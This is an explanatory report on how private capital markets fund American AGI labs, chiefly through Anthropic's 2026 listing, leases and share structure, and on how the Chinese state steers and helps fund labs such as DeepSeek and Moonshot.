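# Private capital, state direction and the international competition to build AGI

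## Private money, state direction and what the comparison asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can do. Companies and institutes in the United States and China are trying to build it, and the two countries fund the work differently. American developers get their money mostly from investors and the profits of large technology companies. In China the government sets priorities, supplies part of the money and regulates the results, while private companies do most of the building. Politicians, executives and scholars disagree about whether that difference changes how fast each country moves, what it builds and how much danger it accepts, and about how it affects relations between the two governments.

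Definitions of AGI vary, so a claim that one country will build it first means little unless the speaker says which definition is meant. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Lu (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, defines it as a system that learns, reasons and adapts across domains, without reference to human performance. Participants in a discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) cared less about test scores than about whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long stretches or shape military outcomes. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI has already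 arrived.

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models whose capabilities are at or near the current best. American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also count if "near" allows for a lag of some months. All of them need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models.

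Capital-market funding is money that investors put into private or public shares, or lend, expecting a profit. A company that spends its own advertising revenue on AI is also using private money, but not capital-market funding. State direction is a government's use of money, orders, licences, procurement or appointments to decide what developers build. It does not require state ownership, and it is not unique to China. American Affairs, a US policy journal, describes the two governments as almost inverses: American authorities put many regulatory barriers in the way of physical construction and hesitate to regulate algorithms, while Chinese authorities actively regulate algorithms and subsidise construction. The US government has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* interprets this as a preference for picking winning firms, whereas Chinese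 policy tends to back whole sectors.

### Who pays, who owns, who decides and who can forbid

Labels such as "state-backed" and "privately funded" conflate four roles: paying for the chips and salaries, owning the company and having a claim on its profits, deciding what to train and when to release it, and having the power to forbid any of this. A government usually holds that last power. At the best-known labs, no single group fills all four roles.

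Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of a listed lab. It joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors now help fund the company and own part of it, but they do not control it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a single share with no claim on profits. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

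*Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, via KSL, 2026) describes the result as insulation from investor pressure. That seems right as far as votes are concerned, but investors can also exert pressure without votes, because a lab that expects to need more capital has to keep them willing to supply it.

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, also separates investment from voting rights, and its investors include the Chinese state. State investors, including the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied about 27% of its second funding round in October 2026, up from 2% of the first round in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of reporting by The Information. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), which draws on company registration records and earlier press accounts, reports that none of the outside investors in the second round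 got a vote. Their money went into a holding partnership. The first round worked the same way, except that the national AI fund, which put in about 2% of the money, stayed outside the non-voting partnership.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still makes the company's decisions. He personally put in roughly 20 billion yuan of the first round, more than any other backer, and told investors that the company was interested only in doing what would make its models more intelligent. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, attributes this to an unnamed source. His control does not limit what Chinese regulators can forbid. The state can license, inspect and ban without a shareholder's vote, so its share of a funding round is a poor measure of how much direction it gives.

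Other arrangements are simpler to place:

- **Google DeepMind** is a lab inside a profitable company: its parent, Alphabet, pays for it, owns it and decides how much compute it gets, and the US government keeps the power to forbid.
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** is a non-profit institute that China's science ministry and the Beijing city government helped to set up in 2018; it has no shareholders, its researchers choose projects within public priorities, and the state that supports it can also stop it.
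- **The Manhattan Project**, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, put all four roles in the hands of the US government, although contractors such as DuPont built and ran much of the plant.

A government's power to forbid can also affect foreign companies. The US government cannot tell DeepSeek what to train, but it can use export controls, which limit the sale of chips, tools or computing services abroad, to stop American companies from selling it certain chips.

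### Pace, priorities and risk posture

Finance might affect three outcomes, and each needs its own test.

Pace is the rate at which a country's best models gain capability. People often confuse it with the lead. Suppose Chinese labs match an American capability eight months after it first appears, and the lag is still eight months two years later. The United States is ahead, but both countries are moving at the same pace. If their paces differed, the lag would grow or shrink over several generations of models. Even a shrinking lag is ambiguous, because a follower can copy what the leader had to discover. The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Two labs could score similarly on a public test but differ widely in their ability to automate research, which the Federation of American Scientists' participants thought mattered more for strategy.

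Priorities are what developers and governments spend scarce money, compute and staff on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption (the spread of AI into use across firms, public services and products) and physical integration, with less talk of AGI except from a few figures such as Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly contrasts the Chinese approach, which treats AI as an input to production, with one that treats AI as the product itself. Confirming such a difference would require budget data showing what share of compute goes to the largest general-purpose training runs and what share goes to factory systems, robots or cheaper versions of existing models.

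Usage figures are weaker evidence about priorities than they look. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones were using generative AI, and a 2025 estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. One counts organisations and the other individuals, and they put different countries ahead. Even an undisputed lead in use could come from better products or cheaper internet access rather than from a difference in what anyone set out to build.

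Risk posture is how much chance of harm a developer or government accepts for speed or advantage, judged by what it does rather than by its speeches or charters. Anthropic's trust, for example, becomes evidence about risk posture when its directors accept a commercial loss for the sake of safety. Other evidence would include a lab holding back a finished model because of test results, a government enforcing a safety rule against a company it wants to succeed, or either of them publishing an incident that embarrasses it. The comparison has to hold the danger roughly constant, because a lab that releases a weaker model after less testing may still be taking a smaller risk than a lab that tests a stronger one for months.

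### Why a difference need not come from finance

The comparison covers only two countries, and they differ in nearly everything that could affect AI. The United States has better access to advanced chips, deeper capital markets, higher incomes and a dominant cloud industry, and it had an early start in large language models. China generates more than twice as much electricity and, by CSIS's count, had about five times as many factory robots in operation in 2024. The two political systems also regulate speech, companies and research differently, regardless of who funds the labs. Any of these differences could confound the comparison by producing a gap that an observer wrongly attributes to private investment or state planning.

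Chips are the hardest case. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to both US export controls and limited capital. It reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years (roughly $18 billion a year), while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) in 2025 alone. Alibaba may be unable to raise or justify more, or it may see little point in budgeting for chips that US law stops suppliers from selling to it. The spending figures are consistent with either explanation.

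The usual remedy, comparing labs with equal compute, would hide much of any effect that finance has on the pace of AI, because the money is mainly for buying compute, for example by paying for data centres. But a comparison that ignores compute would count the effect of export controls as an effect of finance. With two countries and a few years of data, there is no clean way to separate the two effects.

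Technology can also affect how much money labs try to raise. 智东西 reports that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round because prices for Nvidia's advanced chips kept rising and because it wanted a cushion in case an AI bubble burst. More generally, labs that already intend to train very large models are the ones that seek very large sums, so a correlation between money and ambition does not show that the money came first.

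It is also hard to attribute a country's priorities to state direction alone. The Brookings account attributes China's interest in efficiency and adoption to both constraints on industry and the government's policy focus. A lab short of chips would look for efficiency whoever owned it.

The American and Chinese systems are also connected. CSIS cites a count of 286 Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges, including Alibaba and Baidu, and notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Qwen includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since some Chinese development relies on American capital and some American companies use Chinese models, national totals don't clearly separate the two countries.

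Comparisons within one country are more informative because they hold the chip rules, political system and national income constant. Researchers can compare a listed American lab with one funded by a parent company, or follow a single lab through a change in its funding. Anthropic before and after its listing, and DeepSeek before and after it took outside money, look like promising cases. But DeepSeek accepted its first external investment in June 2026 and Anthropic has been public for only a few weeks, so it is too early to expect much from either. Earlier technologies and formal models of races can fill some of the gap, though they rely on analogy or assumption.

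### Three rival answers

One answer is that financing shapes the race. Investors who have put money into achieving a general-purpose breakthrough need it to happen, so the companies they fund work towards it and resist anything that slows them. CSIS argues that the United States has become "increasingly optimized" for a path that depends on high-end chips, enormous data centres and continued scaling. Companies also have a reason to describe the race as a national contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese competitors. If this answer is right, labs in the same country with different funders should behave differently.

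A second answer is that state ambition plays the leading role, with governments deciding what they want and money following. The American and Chinese governments have both published AI strategies for about a decade. Lu, a scholar at a Shanghai institute, traces American policy from a 2016 White House report and Chinese policy from a 2017 national plan. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If this answer is right, labs under the same government should converge on its priorities, whoever funds them.

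The evidence that the Chinese state is driving towards AGI is mixed at best. The Wire China finds no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project there. Lu says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. This is slightly too strong, because a Politburo statement of April 2023 urged attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". Lu also rejects a simple split between state-led and market-led models, and treats the two as different ways of sustaining long and uncertain research.

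The last answer is that security rivalry makes both countries behave alike, whoever funds their AI development. Each government fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage, and each step one takes to protect itself alarms the other. International-relations scholars call this a security dilemma. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin identifies the premise behind Washington's fear, that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently, and questions whether US strategy should rest on it. Senior US officials talk in these terms. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". If this answer is right, the two countries should show similar secrecy, urgency and tolerance for danger despite their different funders.

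Rendall and colleagues doubt that such convergence has happened yet. They see little public evidence that China is sprinting to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted, and they trace much of the lobbying behind that story to the technology industry. If they are right, private financing could start the rivalry that later makes the two governments behave alike, so similar behaviour would not rule out finance as the original cause.

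## How capital markets pay for American AGI development

How far investors can steer American labs depends on how much the labs need their money. That became easier to check in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, sold shares to the public in June and Anthropic did the same in November, because both had to publish accounts. Anthropic's filings are more useful because AI is its whole business. They suggest that it has so far needed surprisingly little of its investors' money to cover its running costs. The money seems to have served mainly to convince suppliers that Anthropic can meet some very large commitments.

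### From one share sale to the next

A frontier lab has to buy compute before it knows what the resulting model can do or how many customers will pay for it. Investors fund this by buying shares at a price that reflects what they expect future models to earn. The lab uses the money to sign long contracts for chips and data centres, either by spending it or by showing suppliers that it has it. It then trains a model, sells access to it, and shows investors the sales figures when it asks for more money. These steps overlap, since a lab is usually signing contracts for a later generation of models while it sells the current one.

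Anthropic completed this cycle in about six months. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue then grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, twelve times the figure for a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In November it sold shares to the public.

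The usual figure for that sale is $81.3 billion, based on the terms Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November of 980 million shares at $83 each. Almost $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who were selling. The final total was larger because the banks running the sale exercised an option on another 147 million shares, which raised the offering to $93.5 billion, and seven suppliers bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Going by the closing figures from Anthropic (2026), the company itself received about $117.6 billion before fees.

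SpaceX's June IPO had raised less than Anthropic's, at $75.0 billion, or $86.25 billion with its own option, but valued the company higher, at $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic received none of that gain because it had already sold its shares at the offer price, but a higher share price would let it raise more money per share next time.

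At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, and about $1.5 trillion including those it may have to issue to employees, Amazon and others. Both share counts come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter. The higher valuation is about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. AllMind puts the equivalent multiple for the May round at 20.5, so most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation between May and November matched a rise in sales.

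To justify such a price, Anthropic would need to be making a profit of roughly $97 billion a year in five years' time. This assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, that Anthropic issues no more shares, and that the shares then trade at 25 times annual profit. With a profit margin of 30%, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $325 billion, nearly five times the third-quarter rate. That is a demanding target, but AI well short of AGI might be enough to reach it. The price is therefore good evidence that investors expect more capable and more widely used models, but weak evidence that they expect AGI.

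Anthropic's plans go further than its share price requires. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable successors) as the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. This evidence suggests that investors are financing an ambition that came from the lab. They could still pressure the lab later, once it has spent their money.

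### Debt, leases and money from suppliers

Anthropic owns few of the machines it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The buildings and chips are on other companies' balance sheets. Those companies can borrow to pay for them because a tenant has promised to pay rent, so other companies owe much of the debt behind Anthropic's compute.

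*Anthropic's S-1*, from the investor website Augment, gives an example from June 2026, when the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly selling lenders about $36 billion of debt in a company set up solely to buy Google's custom AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, was to support the safer portions of the debt in case the used chips were worth less than expected. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would be left with the chips and Broadcom's guarantee.

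Some of the borrowing is more direct. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% annual interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so each dollar borrowed becomes about $1.54 of debt after five years. The arrangement makes sense for a company whose revenue is growing much faster than 9% a year, but quickly gets expensive otherwise.

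Suppliers also buy shares. Google and the chip designer Nvidia each put $10 billion into the November placement, AMD put in $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC supplied the rest. Much of this money will return to the companies that invested it. Cape Fear Advisors finds that Anthropic owes Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years and owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by mid-2033. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business at about $121.3 billion.

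Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier that funds its customer can make demand for its own products look stronger than it is. The effect is small for the November sale, because the suppliers' $26.0 billion is about 3% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on compute and related infrastructure. Older investments matter more. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering and Amazon owned 14.6%. Amazon also holds notes, most of them not yet converted into shares. It acquired all the notes for $6.2 billion, and the shares they convert into were worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. Both companies profit from Anthropic's growth as sellers of compute and as shareholders.

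### Can revenue cover the compute commitments?

Press accounts of the October prospectus put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has since raised the figure twice, to $895.4 billion on 2 November and to $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest figure and a schedule of when the spending falls due.

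Revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter is about $68 billion a year. At that rate, $900.9 billion is a little over 13 years of revenue. The October figure would have been nearly 12. If revenue instead starts at $68 billion in the first year and doubles each year, it comes to $136 billion, $272 billion and $544 billion in the next three, and the running total passes $900.9 billion towards the end of the fourth year.

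This example assumes that all revenue is available for compute, when Anthropic also has to pay staff, taxes and interest. It leaves out the cash the company already holds and any compute it has yet to order. Most importantly, it treats a bill that runs until 2045 as if it were due at once. Only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030.

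If Anthropic's revenue did not grow at all, the commitments scheduled for next year would slightly exceed next year's revenue. Revenue would have to grow by about 28% a year to equal the commitments due by the end of 2030. It would have to grow by about 75% a year to bring in two dollars for each dollar of committed compute, roughly the ratio Anthropic achieved in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has recently grown many times faster than that, but few companies have sustained 75% annual growth for four years from a starting point of $68 billion.

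The cycle can break in several places, most obviously sales. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% by value of the $630 billion in large infrastructure contracts examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A lab could lose customers by falling behind a competitor, even if AI progress didn't slow. Mowshowitz thinks something like this happened on a small scale in the third quarter, when Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to about 45% after users had disliked several of its models and OpenAI had released a strong one.

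Buying too little compute is also costly. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo reports that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a lab that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not be able to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said the company plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile of its range, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. That is reassuring only if the range is right, and nobody has much experience of forecasting sales of this kind.

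The last weak point is the next round of financing. Even while sales are growing, investors might refuse to buy shares at an acceptable price, or lenders might demand more interest. Anthropic is less exposed to this than its commitments suggest. Tully found that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and expected the offering to take the total well over $200 billion. That would cover the coming year's commitments almost three times over, even with no sales.

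### What shareholders can and cannot force

The founders' voting majority and the trust's hold on the board depend on five classes of common stock, which separate the right to vote from the right to share in profits. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
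| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1% also applies to the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust and the founders can therefore elect the entire board between them. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' percentage. Even if all the ordinary shareholders voted the same way, they would lose an ordinary vote to the founders. They cannot replace the chief executive, force a sale of the company or make it train a model sooner.

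Public investors do have some rights. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes generally follow the proportions of the Class A vote, so public investors could decide a dispute among the founders. Delaware law also lets shareholders who together hold at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, so such a suit looks like a weak tool for forcing faster or slower development.

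Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Founders and employees generally own company stock, so the people best placed to override the financially disinterested trustees have a great deal of money at stake.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) nevertheless expects the listing to bring new pressure for profit. That pressure would have to come from something other than shareholder votes. A falling share price makes employees' pay worth less and new capital more expensive, and contracts can give an investor more influence than shares do. Rijo notes, for example, that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do.

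OpenAI's history shows that informal pressure can overturn a decision the board had the legal power to make. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, after what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. The investors' influence is hard to isolate because most of the staff were also threatening to leave.

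### Labs with other sources of money

OpenAI has the same basic need as Anthropic but has met it privately. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the website anintent, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank would provide $110 billion. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply compute, accounted for well over half of the round. OpenAI also drafted a prospectus in 2026, but it said in June that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind. By late October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected one in 2027.

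OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot check its commitments as they can Anthropic's. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years but gave no schedule of payments. By most press accounts, OpenAI was then spending far more than it earned. It probably needs continued outside investment more than any other large American lab. Its investors do not formally control it, because a non-profit foundation has appointed the board since a restructuring in October 2025.

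Advertising revenue funds Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab. Their parent companies were making large profits long before they had chatbots, and can pay for training runs without outside investors' approval. Both parents are publicly listed, but their founders hold most of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of that structure to such arrangements. If Google DeepMind and Meta pursue AGI as hard as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the need to please new investors can't be their main reason.

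Still, spending has grown so large that even these parent companies borrow. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital expenditure for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. These forecasts total roughly $500 billion, excluding Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, though some of the money, especially Amazon's, pays for things other than AI. Meta had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and moved a data centre in Louisiana into a $27 billion joint venture financed mostly by outside investors. Meta could have built less instead of borrowing, but a young lab with no other business needs outside money to stay at the frontier.

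Adding these totals to the labs' own commitments would count some spending twice. When Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the building counts as both Google's capital expenditure and Anthropic's commitment.

xAI is somewhere between these cases. It merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX then raised its money from the public in June. Investors bought shares in a company that launches rockets, sells satellite internet and trains AI models, and they cannot withdraw support from one part and keep the others. So xAI uses outside capital without having to justify itself to investors separately. It also has an odd source of help. CNBC found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre in Memphis, as anintent recounts. That is $15 billion a year from one lab to the owner of a competing one.

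### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, prices rise higher than later profits could justify, and people keep buying because they expect to sell for more. DeepSeek raised a financial cushion against a bubble in October, which shows that some labs take the possibility seriously.

People who think this is a bubble point out that costs are fixed while sales are uncertain, that supplier investments could spread one company's trouble to the others, and that some contracts are long. Global Data Center Hub found that some of the power deals behind Anthropic's leases run for 20 years, while its chip leases last about five, so someone will have to pay for electricity in the 2040s even if Anthropic is no longer a tenant. The investor Michael Burry also argued in November 2025 that large technology companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over more years than the chips will be useful.

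Much of the evidence against a bubble comes from Anthropic's accounts. In the year to September 2026, 11,900 customers each spent more than $100,000, up from 950 a year earlier. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to about two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully. In the first half of 2026 the business brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for those six months, but nearly all of it was an accounting charge, recorded because the notes it must repay in shares had become more valuable. Unlike a typical bubble company, Anthropic also still had most of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and had $131 billion left.

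The third-quarter loss is also consistent with the reply. Anthropic had not reserved enough compute, so it paid a premium to get more at short notice. If the industry had already built too much, that compute would have been cheap. A shortage also weakens Burry's objection, because old chips keep earning rent while new ones are scarce.

But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2031, and about $449 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030. The reply also relies heavily on one company, which may be unusually healthy. Some of the customers may be start-ups spending investors' money, in which case part of the demand would disappear if a downturn made capital scarce. The evidence suggests that buyers want the capacity now in use, but it does not show whether they will pay a profitable price for the much larger amount that companies have agreed to build. Investors could lose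 heavily even if AI proves as useful as its developers hope, because competition might pass most of the benefit to customers.

A crash would affect the labs at different speeds. Google DeepMind could continue on its parent's advertising income, perhaps with fewer chips. Anthropic could run on its reserves for a year or two, and might get compute cheaply from companies that had built too much. OpenAI would probably have to cut its plans first, unless its existing backers decided they had too much invested to let it fail. The heaviest losses might fall on lenders and landlords that own specialised buildings and have no AI business.

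## How the Chinese state steers AI and who pays the Chinese labs

China's leading labs get most of their money from the profits of large companies, venture capital and, since January 2026, the stock market. American labs rely on the same kinds of sources. The Chinese government also steers the labs through plans, investment funds, subsidies, research institutes, public purchasing and licences. These tools differ greatly in how much pressure they can put on a company, from paying for things it already wanted to do to keeping its product off the market.

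### What national plans can do

National plans mainly influence officials. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The more specific AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for 70% integration of AI in six broad areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The current five-year plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than fifty times, almost five times as often as the previous one.

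These plans work through officials' career incentives, without ordering any particular company to train a particular model. Provincial and city officials win promotion by showing visible results in favoured sectors, so they compete to attract AI companies when Beijing sets a new national priority. Ministries also set numerical targets based on the plans. A manufacturing initiative from January 2026 calls for three to five general-purpose industrial models, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027. American Affairs treats such figures as signals of Beijing's priorities and notes that local officials decide the details.

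Competition among provinces can become excessive. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. His complaint suggests that Beijing finds it easier to start a rush into a sector than to control who joins it.

### Guidance funds and the private money that follows

A guidance fund is a state-sponsored fund that buys stakes in companies in sectors the government favours. The finance and industry ministries oversee the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Provinces that want national money usually have to commit some of their own. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, is developing a fund of about $13 billion. State-owned banks can also lend. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry.

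A fund can keep a young company in business, persuade it to move to a particular city and write conditions into the investment contract. It has much less influence over a company that can raise money elsewhere. The national AI fund totals 60 billion yuan, less than three-fifths of what DeepSeek raised in October 2026 alone.

For *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman assembled data on Chinese government and private venture funds and the AI companies they invested in. They compared which companies each kind of fund chose, how those companies grew afterwards and which kind of fund invested first. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds put about $184 billion into some 9,600 AI companies.

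Government funds invested more widely across the country than private funds did. They also chose companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private money tended to follow government money, especially when a company's home government had directly backed it despite a weak record.

The economists' explanation is mainly that local officials know local companies, so outsiders can learn about a company from the officials' decision to invest in it. But private investors could also be investing because they expect subsidies and government contracts, and fast growth is easier from a low starting point. The investments average about $19 million per company and the data end in 2023, so the study describes China's broad AI industry much better than the few labs trying to build AGI.

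### Vouchers, institutes and public customers

Compute vouchers are local subsidies for renting data-centre time. They typically cover 30–60% of the cost, and most are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, although Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. These sums could determine whether a small start-up trains a model at all, but they are negligible compared with a frontier lab's budget.

Vouchers can still influence choices at the margin. Beijing's city government refunds 40% of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30% of the cost of foreign compute. A company therefore pays 60% of the list price for Chinese compute and 70% for foreign compute, so the Chinese option stays cheaper until its list price for the same work is about 17% higher. Hangzhou also pays 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry.

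Governments have more direct control over research institutes, which they fund and whose priorities they can set. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen gets provincial and municipal money. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set up Zhejiang Lab as a joint venture in 2017. Such institutes can train researchers and do work with no immediate market, but they can't make a private lab use the results.

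The state has influence over AI labs as a customer. A ministry or state-owned company can insist on Chinese chips or on keeping its data in its own building, and a lab that wants the contract has to comply. This influence varies by lab. DeepSeek earns most of its revenue by charging businesses and developers for access to its models, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), so it can probably do without any one public customer. Many local governments installed DeepSeek's models on their own systems in early 2025, but because the models are open-weight, these installations did not necessarily bring DeepSeek any money or give the governments any influence over it.

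### Registration and limits on foreign money

Registration gives the state more control over companies. Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape* that since 2023, companies have had to file their generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. A regulator can delay a launch until the company changes what the model says about forbidden subjects. It can't use registration to make a company build something, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

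China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, which affects who can fund its AI labs. Companies such as Alibaba have worked around the ownership restrictions by listing an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts. The government can also review takeovers, and in January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Leaving the country therefore does not guarantee that a company will escape Chinese regulators.

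These rules can block a foreign buyer and push labs towards domestic investors, many of whom need the government's goodwill, but they don't replace the money they keep out. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has also barred American investors from funding Chinese developers of very large models, so the shortage of American money in Chinese labs is only partly Beijing's choice.

### Profits, venture capital and the Hong Kong stock exchange

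Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, pay for AI mostly with profits from shopping, games and advertising, much as Google and Meta do. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital expenditure for 2026. That is slightly more than DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds.

Some of this profit goes to competing labs. In the financial year that ended in March 2024, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Tencent has invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek, according to Zheng (郑), and continues to train its own models. Google and Amazon have made similar investments in Anthropic.

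Moonshot has relied on venture capital from specialist funds and Alibaba. Jiang put its valuation at $30 billion in June 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other model developers, went public in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026 and together raised about $1.2 billion, roughly 1% of what Anthropic received from its share sales in November. Zhipu had earlier taken money from investment companies owned by several cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, so its shareholders include local governments as well as stock-market investors.

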